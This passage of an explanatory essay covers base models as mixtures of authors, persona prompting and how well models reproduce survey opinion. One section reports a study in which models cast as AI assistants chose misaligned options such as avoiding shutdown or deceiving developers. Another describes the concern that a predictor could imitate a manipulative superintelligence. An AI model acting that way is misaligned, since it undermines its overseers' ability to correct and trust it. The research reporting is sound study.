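# What it means to align a model that predicts a whole population of authors

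## What does a base model predict, and what could aligning it mean?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and returns probabilities for what comes next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing (web pages, books, forum threads, computer code), adjusting it until it predicts each piece of that writing well from the pieces before it. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Few people use base models directly. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on assistant models. Developers make these from base models through post-training, which is further training on example answers and on rewards.

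Aligning an AI system roughly means getting it to act as people intend, or as it ought to. With an assistant, it is clear whose behavior to align, because the assistant writes as one speaker with one job. A base model has no single speaker and can continue the writing of any of the millions of people who wrote its training text. Those people disagree about many things, so the model may give several incompatible answers if it is asked the same political question twenty times. Anyone who wants to align it has to decide whether its answers should reflect the whole range of what people think, the most common view, or the view of a particular speaker.

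### Why prediction leads to frequencies

Language models handle text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Given the context "The capital of France is", a base model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, with most of the probability on "Paris". To generate text, software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again.

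During training, the document already supplies the next token, so none has to be drawn. The training procedure penalizes the model by the log loss (or cross-entropy loss), which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. The loss is zero when the probability is 1 and one bit when it is one half, and it grows without limit as the probability nears zero.

A made-up survey question shows where this leads. How often should the public library open on Sundays: (A) every Sunday, (B) some Sundays, or (C) never? Suppose the question turns up again and again in the training text, and that 55% of the authors who answer it choose A, 30% choose B and 15% choose C. Suppose too that nothing before the answer gives away who is writing. If the model assigns the answers probabilities q(A), q(B) and q(C), its average loss on the item is

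−[0.55 log₂ q(A) + 0.30 log₂ q(B) + 0.15 log₂ q(C)].

A model that puts 90% on A and 5% on each of the other two answers has an average loss of 2.03 bits. Spreading the probability evenly lowers the loss to 1.58 bits. The minimum is 1.41 bits, reached only with probabilities of 55%, 30% and 15%. A model that put everything on A would incur an infinite loss the first time an author wrote B. Minimizing the loss therefore means predicting each answer in proportion to how often authors write it, rather than settling on the best-supported one.

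That is the minimum, but training might stop well short of it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple reason to expect a decent match anyway. Suppose a model gives A 70% on the library item, where the authors' share is 55%. We can multiply the probability of A by a factor s, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. At s = 1 the slope of the loss (in natural logarithms) is 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15, so reducing s slightly lowers the loss. The slope there is zero only when the model's probability for A equals the authors' share. Training searches for changes that lower the loss, so it should have found one this crude. The argument requires only that the model has no easy improvements left, even if it isn't the best possible predictor.

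The mechanism has good experimental support. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 responses to each of many questions, grouped those with the same meaning ("Paris", "It's Paris"), and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 experiments on base and post-trained models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models that answered directly, including the smallest, were well calibrated, meaning that when the largest group held 70% of the responses, it was correct about 70% of the time. Calibration broke down on mathematics problems when the models wrote out their reasoning first, and post-training often disrupted it too. The questions covered trivia and mathematics and had right answers, so the results are evidence that pretraining produces sensible frequencies, but not that any model's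 opinions match a survey.

A model could predict the answers to the library survey item exactly and still drift when it writes a page about libraries. A survey answer can be a single letter, but an essay runs to hundreds of tokens, each of which depends on earlier tokens the model generated. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes how errors build up as a model generates text, and cites earlier work in which models' output grew more random the longer it ran.

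### A mixture of authors

In the library item the authors were anonymous. Usually the context says something about the writer, and a good predictor has to make use of it. Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, writes the distribution that a base model approximates as an average over possible authors:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here c is the context, the text so far, and u is a continuation of it. The author, z, is defined broadly to include who they are, what they believe and want, and what they are trying to say. The term p(z | c) is the probability that this author is writing, given the text so far. The term p(u | c, z) is the probability that this author would write u next. The integral multiplies the two probabilities and adds up the results over every possible author.

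With two kinds of author, the integral becomes a sum. Suppose half the writers are parents, who answer A, B and C at rates of 80%, 15% and 5%, and the other half are not, and answer at rates of 30%, 45% and 25%. The mixture gives answer A a probability of 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.55, and B and C probabilities of 0.30 and 0.15. The basic way a prompt changes which voices appear is by shifting the weights in this sum. If the context mentions a school run, for example, the weight on parents goes up and the predicted rates move towards 80%, 15% and 5%.

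The equation describes the text, not how the network produces it. According to Kang, the network's internal states only have to behave as if they tracked the author; the network need not store a list of authors or calculate p(z | c) anywhere. The model approaches this mixture only in an idealised limit, where the data are representative and training runs to completion.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) is the usual source for the idea, and it includes a test on a toy world. The toy world was an encyclopedia with three equally common kinds of author. One kind believed a certain set of propositions, another believed a different set, and the last believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article had a single author, whom the text never identified. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles, each ten propositions long, and trained a small neural network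 to predict them. The network's own articles split almost evenly among the three kinds (31%, 33% and 36%). A linear classifier given the network's internal state at the fifth token could identify the kind of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for one kind of author, the network generated propositions of that kind 89% of the time.

So the network as a whole had no particular beliefs about its small world, though each article it wrote was mostly consistent. Andreas argues that the same is true of real models, and that a belief belongs to the author the model is imitating at that point, not to the model as a whole. He grants that real models infer authors much less cleanly than the toy network did.

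The essay *Simulators* (2022), by a writer who goes by janus, gave this view its best-known vocabulary. It calls a model trained on prediction a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra. Janus compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern a thief and a police officer alike, whatever their aims. Under what janus calls the prediction orthogonality thesis, a predictive model can likewise produce characters with any goals, because training rewards it for predicting text accurately, not for any character's success. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends this picture to assistants, treating the assistant as one character that post-training selects and refines.

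Some people who take the predictive view don't think authors are the right unit. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, argue that a capable model must also represent the world around the author, since what people write depends on what is happening to them. They compare the training data to footage from a camera. The model predicts whatever text results from the whole process of writing, posting, scraping and filtering. This matters for opinions because some people post more than others. If the people in the library example who answer C post about it four times as often as anyone else, the answers in the text are 38% A, 21% B and 41% C. A perfect predictor of that text would make "never" the most common answer, although only 15% of the people hold that view.

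### Three candidate targets

In the rest of the library example, the text and the population again both split 55/30/15. We can now consider how an aligned model would respond to the question.

It might *match the distribution*. Over many samples, the model answers A 55% of the time, B 30% and C 15%. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls this distributional pluralism, which means that the model's answers have the same spread as those of a chosen population. An ideal base model would do this with no further training if the chosen population is the one that wrote the text.

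Or it might give *the mode*, the most common answer, which is A every time. For a one-token answer, this doesn't require a different model either, because the operator can set the software to pick the most probable token instead of drawing one at random.

The remaining candidate is *a chosen persona*, where somebody picks a speaker and the model answers as that speaker would. If the persona is a librarian who wants longer hours but knows the staffing budget, the answer may be B every time, even though most of the population disagrees. The roadmap's closest term for this is steerable pluralism, which means a user or developer can get the model to faithfully reflect a given perspective. The assistant character of a commercial chatbot is also a persona, and its designers may well prefer that it give no opinion on library hours.

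The same work also describes Overton pluralism, in which a response sets out the whole range of reasonable answers. This concerns what a response contains, not which answer the model picks, so it can be combined with any of the other targets.

None of these objectives is complete until someone specifies which people it refers to. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that researchers state the human reference (everybody, one country, or one subgroup) along with the objective. For example, "match the distribution" means 55/30/15 if the reference is the whole town, but 80/15/5 if it is only the town's parents.

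### Measuring the gap

Researchers use several numbers to compare a model's answers with a population's, and the numbers can disagree about which model is closer.

Entropy measures how evenly the answers are spread. It is the sum of each share multiplied by minus its base-2 logarithm. For the library item, that is 0.47 + 0.52 + 0.41, or about 1.41 bits. This equals the lowest possible loss, because even a perfect predictor can't remove the uncertainty about which author is writing. With three options, the maximum is 1.58 bits, when all are equally common, and a model that always gives the same answer has an entropy of zero.

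Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. For a model that always answers A, the differences are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.15, so the distance is 0.45, meaning that 45% of the model's answers would have to change to match the other distribution.

Wasserstein distance also counts how far each answer has to move. It suits questions whose options have an order, as these do, since "some Sundays" lies between "every Sunday" and "never". If each step along the scale counts as 1, turning the population's answers into all A's means moving the 30% at B by one step and the 15% at C by two, for a total of 0.60. *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2024) uses this measure to compare models with the Pew Research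 Center's panel of US adults.

| Model's behaviour | A / B / C (%) | Entropy (bits) | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the population | 55 / 30 / 15 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Always gives the mode | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Persona that always answers B | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Population's shares reversed | 15 / 30 / 55 | 1.41 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The model in the bottom row has the population's opinions backwards, yet its answers have exactly the right amount of variety. Entropy can therefore show that a model's answers have narrowed, but not that they are right. Total variation ranks the backwards model ahead of the one that always gives the mode, while Wasserstein distance ranks the backwards model last. Wasserstein distance also rates the B persona better than total variation does, because a middling answer is never more than one step from anybody's.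 But it depends on the spacing between answers, so somebody has to decide whether "never" is as far from "some Sundays" as "some Sundays" is from "every Sunday".

### Accurate about people, or well behaved

All of these distances measure how accurately a model predicts what people write. A model that says "never" 15% of the time makes no error by that standard. But a model that produces threats, slurs and false medical advice as often as people write them is just as accurate, and hardly anyone would call it aligned.

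The conflict between accurate prediction and good behaviour is easiest to see with truth. In janus's account, prediction training makes a model realistic, not correct, and a realistic continuation of a confused person's post is more confusion. Kalai and colleagues note that base models can repeat the misconceptions in their data. They also prove that clean data would not eliminate errors, because some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but its probabilities would then no longer fit the text, making it a worse predictor.

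The conflict also affects how a model behaves when a prompt casts it as an AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) use the term "alignment prior" for the spread of good and bad behaviour that a base model draws on when prompted to act as a given persona. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing only what the training text said about AI. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving its developers. The model trained on ordinary web text picked the misaligned option 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%. Adding synthetic documents about badly behaved AIs, at about 1% of the training text, raised it to 51%, and adding the same amount about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9%.

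The 45% rate is not a sign of a strongly malicious character, since choosing randomly between two options would score 50%. The synthetic documents also covered the same scenarios as the test, so some of the measured effect should be discounted. On separate questions that no synthetic document covered, the extra bad examples made no difference (40% with or without them), but the good examples still reduced the rate to 6%. That reduction is hard to attribute to overlap with the test. Each model was using its training documents to predict how an AI assistant would act, and changing those documents changed the model's behavior.

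Hubinger and colleagues point out that one shouldn't trust a person who is doing their best to imitate a malign superintelligence, or a model doing the same, however well it predicts. As AI systems write more of the text online, a prompt meant to elicit a careful human expert may instead elicit a prediction of another AI's output, with no outward sign of the switch. Bereska and Gavves (2023) argue in *Taming Simulators* that the simulator view therefore moves much of the work of alignment from the model to the characters it produces. That fits the persona target well but fits distribution matching badly, because distribution matching is judged on the whole set of characters and how often each one appears.

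## How does a prompt decide whose voice continues the text?

By shifting the weights in the mixture of authors, a prompt can change a base model's answer without changing what any author would say.

In a made-up town forum, people argue about whether to build another car park. Drivers write 70% of the posts and bus riders write the other 30%. Drivers say yes 80% of the time, and bus riders 20%. If the context gives no clue about the writer, the predicted share of yes answers is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.

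Now suppose a post begins by grumbling about a late bus. Some drivers' posts begin that way too, but only 20% of them, against 60% of bus riders' posts. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. To apply it, we multiply each type's weight by the chance that this type would produce the clue, then rescale so that the weights add up to 1:

- Drivers: 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and 0.14 / 0.32 ≈ 0.44
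- Bus riders: 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 0.56

The predicted share of yes answers is now 0.44 × 0.8 + 0.56 × 0.2, or about 46%, so the predicted majority has switched from yes to no even though nobody in the town has changed their mind.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. The odds of a driver against a bus rider start at 7 to 3. The clue is three times as likely from a bus rider, so the odds become 7 to 9. Only that ratio matters, so a clue that both types produce equally often leaves the odds unchanged, however vivid it is. A second, independent clue of the same strength would make the odds 7 to 27 and lower the yes share to 32%. No clue can raise the weight of an author who starts at zero.

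This makes it hard to know what a base model's opinion distribution "really" is, because even a bare question has a spelling, a format and a choice of words that some authors are more likely than others to have used.

### The model's own words are evidence too

Because the model's own answers join the context, they shift the weights just as the user's words do.

Suppose the forum post asks a second question, about cheaper parking permits, on which drivers and bus riders split in the same proportions. If the model drew "yes" on the car park, the weight on drivers rises from 44% to 76%, and the chance of a second yes is 65%. If it drew "no", the weight on drivers falls to 16%, and the chance of a yes is 30%. After a few more answers, one type has nearly all the weight. An ideal predictor therefore settles on one author within a conversation, and which one it settles on depends on random early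 draws.

We can ask the model ten such questions in one conversation, or start a fresh conversation for each question, with the same grumble about the bus at the top. Either way, each question gets 46% yes over many runs. But about 30% of the single conversations contain eight or more yes answers, compared with only about 3% of the sets of ten fresh conversations. The single conversations resemble a town of drivers and bus riders, while the fresh ones resemble a town where everyone settles every issue by tossing the same slightly unfair coin. A researcher who compares the model with a survey one question at a time can't detect this difference, but one who checks whether the people who favour the car park also favour cheap permits can.

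Before the model answers anything, its prediction for the second question is 46%. As a check, we can average its predictions after each possible answer to the first question, weighted by the probability of that answer. This gives 0.46 × 0.65 + 0.54 × 0.30, which is also 46%. The model's own draws add no information about the world, so on average they shouldn't change its predictions. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

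### How closely real models follow Bayes' rule

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes the theory that people usually cite here. It addresses in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. For example, given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". In the paper's account, every training document has a hidden "concept", which a post from the Stanford AI Lab describes as a set of document-level statistics, such as the document's vocabulary, its format and the relations between its words. The paper's formula is the mixture of authors with concepts in place of authors.

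Under certain conditions, enough examples provably single out the right concept. After n examples, the evidence for a wrong concept relative to the right one is exp(n·r), where r is the average log likelihood ratio per example. If r is negative, the wrong concept's weight shrinks exponentially towards zero. On the forum, each grumble about the bus multiplies the odds that the writer is a driver by one third, so r is −log 3 and ten grumbles would reduce those odds almost to zero.

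A string of examples does not read like ordinary text. An encyclopedia, for instance, would not go straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Each jump between examples adds some misleading evidence, and the theorem holds only if the useful evidence within an example outweighs it. Longer examples therefore help, and both their questions and their answers count as evidence.

Xie and colleagues then trained small networks on artificial documents built from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. When the examples came from concepts missing from the training data, the networks failed to learn from them. If the same holds for human authors, example answers can select a kind of author represented in the training data but can't create a new kind. Accuracy also varied by 10% to 40% between orderings of the same four examples. Multiplying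 the odds by independent clues gives the same product in any order, so the networks don't appear to be updating in exactly that way.

The martingale property allows a more direct test. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, showed models 50 simulated flips of a biased or fair coin and had them generate more. Most models' predictions held steady over the next 25 flips, with GPT-4 the main exception. Drift was more common over 100 flips. In a second test, which used numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian prediction under other settings.

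Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They also give a reason why length should matter. If a model has a small chance p of slipping at each step, the chance of at least one slip in m steps is 1 − (1 − p)^m. If p is 1%, that chance is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100.

The models are not exactly Bayesian, but the looser claim holds up fairly well. Evidence in the prompt moves their predictions in roughly the direction Bayes' rule would, and the predictions stay roughly consistent over short runs. The size of the update is less reliable, and so are answers late in a long run, such as a simulated respondent's fortieth. The tests used coin flips rather than opinions, and models from 2023 or earlier, so the exact run lengths shouldn't be applied to a current model filling in a survey.

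### A label is text about a group

A persona prompt conditions a model on the words in the prompt, though the person writing it usually wants to condition on a fact, such as that the text's author is a retired farmer. Hubinger and colleagues compare training data to camera footage. A user can condition the model on what the camera shows, which they call an observation conditional, but not on the state of the world behind it. The words "a retired farmer" are an observation, and the model has to infer what sort of document contains them.

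Suppose that of every 100 passages containing those words, retired farmers wrote 10, and reporters, novelists and grandchildren wrote the other 90. A good predictor that sees only the phrase gives the farmers 10% of the weight, so its continuation is mostly what other people think a retired farmer would say. The prompt "I sold the herd in 2009 and my knees have been grateful since" probably reverses the proportions, even though it doesn't contain the word "farming".

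Kang describes the aim as deep binding, which means that the model answers as members of a group would, and not as outsiders imitate them. The common ways of conditioning differ a good deal in how well they should serve it:

| Form of prompt | Example | What it suggests about the writer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct label | "You are a Hispanic woman" | Someone giving instructions about a character |
| Third-person label | "Think of a Hispanic woman" | An outsider describing a type |
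| Name | "Ms. Hernandez" | Gender and ancestry, by association |
| Interview | A question about gender, which the interviewee answers | Someone speaking for herself |
| Language | The question in Spanish | A Spanish speaker, from any country |
| Example answers | Replies to earlier survey questions | Someone with these views, whatever their background |
| Backstory | A page of first-person life story | One person, with a history and a manner |

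Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, measured how much some of these choices matter. In 47 earlier studies, they found three ways to assign the role (direct, third person and interview) and three ways to signal demographics (a name, a plain label such as "a Hispanic woman", and a structured label such as "a person of gender 'female'"). They tested all nine combinations on five assistant models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

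In all five models' self-descriptions, names and the interview format each reduced the words that distinguished one group's descriptions from another's. On 100 opinion questions from Pew surveys, the best model, OLMo-2-7B, gave answers with an average Wasserstein distance from the real groups' answers of 0.12 with labels in an interview format, and 0.14 with labels in a direct or third-person prompt. With names, the distance was 0.14 in every format. Random answers scored 0.25. Lutz and colleagues recommend both names and interviews for better alignment with opinion, but for this model these results support only interviews, and only slightly.

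The interview result is what one would expect if labels are ambiguous, since in an interview the person states the label in their own words. Another possible explanation is that an interview already looks like a survey, but layout can't fully explain the result. Moon and colleagues gave base models the same demographic facts either as a list of lettered multiple-choice answers or as a few first-person sentences, and the survey-like list did worse in five of six comparisons. Wording also matters less than the choice of model. Two of the larger models that Lutz and colleagues tested, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, matched the survey worse than random answers did.

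Names can also be ambiguous. The researchers chose surnames common among particular groups in the United States. They meant "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" to be a Black American, but one model made him a history enthusiast from Paris. The surname is decent evidence that he is French, and nothing else in the prompt ruled that out.

A question in Spanish should raise the weight the model gives to people who write Spanish, and a description of a person can also change the language the model writes in. Lutz and colleagues prompted only in English, but up to 10.5% of the texts generated for Hispanic personas were in another language, against at most 0.8% for other racial groups. This happened most often when the prompt used a plain label such as "a Hispanic woman", and it almost disappeared when the prompt used a name. The label seems to have evoked a stereotype of someone who switches into Spanish, even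 though the task was to describe oneself in English.

### Building a respondent from a life story

If a label is weak evidence about who is writing, a page of autobiography should be much stronger. It can establish a person's age, region, temper, grudges and way of talking without the experimenter having to list them. Experimenters need thousands of such pages that together resemble a real population, and there are too few published memoirs and oral histories to supply them. Anthology, a method from Moon and colleagues, gets them from a base model in four steps.

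The researchers gave OpenAI's base model davinci-002 an open question ("Tell me about yourself", with prompts about age, childhood and what matters to the person) and collected about 10,000 stories in response. They sampled at the model's own probabilities, without giving likely tokens extra weight. One narrator is a 23-year-old who came from the Dominican Republic at three, plays guitar and piano, and sits near the back of the cinema to get away from people who talk. The prompt specified none of these details. Each story is a fresh draw from the mixture of authors, and it narrows to one particular person as the text gets longer.

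A story may never mention income or education, so the researchers have to estimate who the narrator is likely to be. An assistant model, GPT-4o, first looks for any age, income or education that the story states. For the rest, the researchers add a demographic question to the end of the story and have the base model Llama 3 answer it 40 times. Unlike a human respondent, a narrator has a probability for each answer rather than one true answer. If 36 of the 40 answers are "female", for example, the narrator counts as female with probability 0.9.

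**The researchers matched narrators to real people.** They took respondents from Pew surveys and scored every pairing of respondent and story. The score is the product of the probabilities that the narrator has each of the respondent's traits. If the respondent is a woman in her fifties with a degree, and a story's narrator is female with probability 0.9, in the right age band with probability 0.75 and a graduate with probability 0.5, the score is 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.34. Greedy matching gives each respondent the highest-scoring story, even if another respondent already has it. The alternative allows each story only one respondent and maximises the total score. This uses more of the stories but forces some poor pairings, and greedy matching usually came closer to the survey results.

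The prompt gives the story, then the matched respondent's real demographics, then the survey. The questions come one after another, and earlier answers stay in the prompt so that one narrator answers the whole survey.

The story in the prompt needs to match the demographics. On one survey, adding a randomly chosen story to the right demographics moved Llama 3's answers further from the real ones, because a detailed story is strong evidence about the author even when it describes the wrong person.

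The researchers also tried the reverse order, in which an assistant model wrote stories to fit a list of traits. One story begins "I am a 65-year-old male who identifies as White non-Hispanic" and then gives his education and household income. Although it is written in the first person, it still reads like a form, and hardly anyone introduces himself that way.

Anthology can correct only for the traits it matches on. If the narrators matched to rural women in their sixties are mostly people who would write about themselves online, matching on age and sex won't bring in women who wouldn't. Kang's later version lengthens the stories by asking the base model a series of oral-history interview questions, and uses an assistant model to reject answers that contradict the story so far. This should make the model stay more consistently with one narrator, but it doesn't change what kinds of people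 the narrators are.

Kang also argues that the method depends on using a base model. A base model treats a life story as the start of a document and continues it. An assistant model, in his account, tends to override the story with its training in safety and politeness, or with a view of how such a person ought to behave.

### When the likeliest author is the wrong one

So far we have assumed that the candidate authors are the sort of people the prompt writer had in mind. Hubinger and colleagues worry about cases where this assumption fails, and expect such cases to become more dangerous as predictors get better.

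Their simplest example is chess. In 1990, a record of an exceptionally strong game almost certainly came from exceptional human players. By 2022, it almost certainly came from a computer. The record could be the same, but the pool of possible authors had changed. The calculation is the same as for the forum. If AI systems write 1% of the documents of some kind, and an AI's document is 200 times as likely to be brilliant as a person's, then the odds that an AI wrote a brilliant one are 200 to 99, or a probability of about 67%. The better the work a prompt asks for, the higher that ratio of 200 could go.

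In some small demonstrations with versions of GPT-3.5, researchers gave the model the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model wrote that no single solution exists, as most documents with that title would. When the researchers added that the document was a technical report from ARC, a research group that works on the problem, the model wrote that it had a full solution. The added detail pointed to a more confident author, but we can't tell from the output whether it also pointed to a more competent one.

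In another sample, the model wrote a bland article about the future of AI and ended it with a note saying that an AI had written it. When the researchers moved the byline to the top, the model named "Sophia" as the author instead. The model's own prose may have become evidence of a machine author by the end of the article. These samples illustrate the mechanism but don't establish it, because each is a single sample and the models' post-training may have taught them to describe themselves as AIs.

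Several other unwanted authors are possible. A strange enough prompt may look like fiction or parody, or like a prompt, in which case the best continuation is more prompt. If the probability shifts to the model itself as author, any output correctly predicts what it would write, so accuracy no longer constrains it. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about requests for something people are very unlikely to produce, such as a complete solution to alignment within a year. A manipulative superintelligence might then be the most likely source, and a good predictor would imitate it.

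That last case requires a predictor far better than the ones in their demonstrations and a request that almost no human could meet. Opinion surveys don't include such requests, but the milder versions still apply to them. A page of lettered questions about income and race, each ending with an instruction to answer (A), (B) or (C), looks more like a test set for language models than like anything a person would write about themselves. An unusual combination of traits may also suggest an invented character.

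Hubinger and colleagues mainly suggest supplying more observations. A claim that appears on several days, with independent reviews and news coverage, is harder to explain as a joke. They also suggest tagging training documents with their web address and date, so that a prompt can specify a source. But a tag is one more observation, and anyone can type a false one into a prompt. It would be strong evidence of the source only if developers had kept false tags out of the training data.

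## How closely do base models reproduce human opinion?

Multiple-choice surveys are the easiest way to compare a model's opinions with people's. Each answer is one letter, so researchers can read the model's opinion distribution from its probabilities for A, B and C instead of drawing thousands of samples. Most of the evidence on how well base models reproduce opinion comes from tests like this, though the early ones measured less than they seemed to.

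### When the prompt names nobody

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built the test that most later work starts from. Their dataset, OpinionQA, has 1,498 questions from 15 Pew surveys of US adults, on subjects from guns to trust in science. They put each question to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, with lettered options and no hint about who was answering. They took the probability of each letter as the next token and rescaled these to add up to 1, ignoring every other continuation. The letters held at least 30% of the probability on average, so for some models this method may have discarded more than half of the probability.

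To score a model, researchers divided the Wasserstein distance between its answers and people's by the largest distance possible on that question, and subtracted the result from 1. A model that always answers A on the library question is 0.60 away from the town's answers, out of a possible 2, so it scores 0.70. A perfect match scores 1. The average over all the questions is the model's representativeness, measured against either the whole public or one group.

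All 60 demographic groups in the surveys were closer to the US public as a whole than any of the nine models was. Most of the models were about as far from the public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change. The scores for particular groups looked like this for three of OpenAI's models:

| Group | ada (base, 350 million parameters) | davinci (base, 175 billion) | text-davinci-003 (feedback-trained, 175 billion) |
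|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Did not finish high school | 0.835 | 0.801 | 0.684 |
| Postgraduate degree | 0.800 | 0.775 | 0.716 |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 0.828 | 0.795 | 0.700 |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.800 | 0.770 | 0.698 |

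The base models' answers most closely matched those of people with low incomes, little schooling and moderate politics. Santurkar and colleagues suggested that the models shared this pattern because they were all trained on text from similar groups of internet writers. OpenAI's feedback-trained models leaned towards liberal, educated and well-off people, although text-davinci-003 matched even those groups less closely than the base model davinci did. AI21's feedback-trained model behaved much like a base model.

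The models date from 2020 to 2022, so the scores are out of date. The oddest result in the table is that ada has the best score in every row, though it is 500 times smaller than davinci and much worse at almost everything. If the score measured how much a model had learned about American opinion, ada should have come last among the base models. The researchers also tried naming a group in the prompt, on 500 questions where the groups often disagree. This helped most of the models a little, with the exception of ada. The improvement was about the same for every group, so the gaps between groups remained.

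The usual reference for comparing models' answers with opinion in different countries is *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. The researchers tested one model, an Anthropic assistant that had already gone through feedback training, so the results are only indirect evidence about base models. When the prompt named no country, the model's answers most resembled those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America, but the resemblance could still be poor. For example, when asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it.

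Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring the model's answers closer to those of people who speak these languages. When asked in Russian, it still answered more like Americans and Canadians than like Russians. Asking how someone from Russia would answer did shift its answers, but sometimes much too far. The probability that it called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable rose from 0.8% to 73.9%, while about 31% of Russians give that answer.

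### What the letters were measuring

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked whether the answer letters that models choose reflect any opinions. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a US Census Bureau survey that covers topics such as sex, health insurance and whether the person has given birth in the past year.

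These questions make a good test because some divide people much more evenly than others. Americans split almost equally on sex, while the great majority answer no when asked whether they have recently given birth. If a model had learned even roughly what the population is like, its answers should have high entropy on the first question and low entropy on the second. But each base model's entropy barely changed from question to question. Entropy did differ between models, and was generally higher in larger ones.

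The main cause was a bias toward the letter A. Suppose a model puts 70% on A and 15% on each of B and C, whatever the options are. On the library question, it seems to favour Sunday opening, but if we reverse the options, it seems to favour closing. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this bias in every model they tested, and it was strongest in the small ones. GPT-2's answers to the question about sex imply a population with too few women when the options are in the standard order, and too many when the order is reversed.

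The standard remedy comes from human surveys, where the order of options also matters. The researchers put each question to the model with its options in every possible order (capped at 5,000 orders for the longest questions, and at 50 for OpenAI's models) and averaged the results. Our made-up model would average one third for each answer, which correctly shows no preference about libraries. The real base models' averaged answers were also close to uniform, regardless of the question or the size of the model.

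Instruction-tuned models varied more between questions after the correction, but their answers were not reliably closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest of all the models, but its answers were nearer to the census than to a uniform spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

A nearly uniform model will still appear to represent some groups better than others. In the library example, parents answer 80/15/5 and everyone else answers 30/45/25. A model that picks a letter at random scores 0.63 against the parents and 0.94 against the others. It has learned nothing about the town, but we might conclude from these scores that it had learned from people without children.

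Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in the surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. The more evenly a group's answers split, the better the models seemed to represent it. In the Pew data, the income, ideology and religion groups with the most even answers were people on low incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics, the same groups that base models had seemed to resemble. People over 65 had the least even answers of any age group, and widowed people had the least even answers of any marital status. Santurkar and colleagues had identified both groups as poorly represented.

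Santurkar and colleagues checked for order effects by shuffling the options once for each question. Scores fell slightly, but the ranking of models and groups stayed about the same. This doesn't separate the two explanations, because shuffling the model's options doesn't change how the human groups answered. If the ranking of groups came from how evenly they answer, it would also stay about the same.

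The correction therefore refutes the claim that early base models reflected the opinions of poorer, moderate Americans. I would not conclude, however, that the models had learned nothing about the public. A question with lettered options, followed by the word "Answer:", looks like an exam question, and the right answer to an exam question is about equally likely to be under any letter. A model that can't predict the right answer could reasonably give each letter the same probability. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also note that small models may not be able to use the lettered format at all. In either case, the bare question is a poor test, and the model may have learned things about the public that the test doesn't detect.

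The format has not worked well with newer models so far either. Lutz and colleagues put a persona in every prompt in their 2025 tests, and two of the larger models still did worse than random answers.

### The people who write the training text

Even a perfect instrument would recover the opinions in the training text, and the people who wrote that text are not the public.

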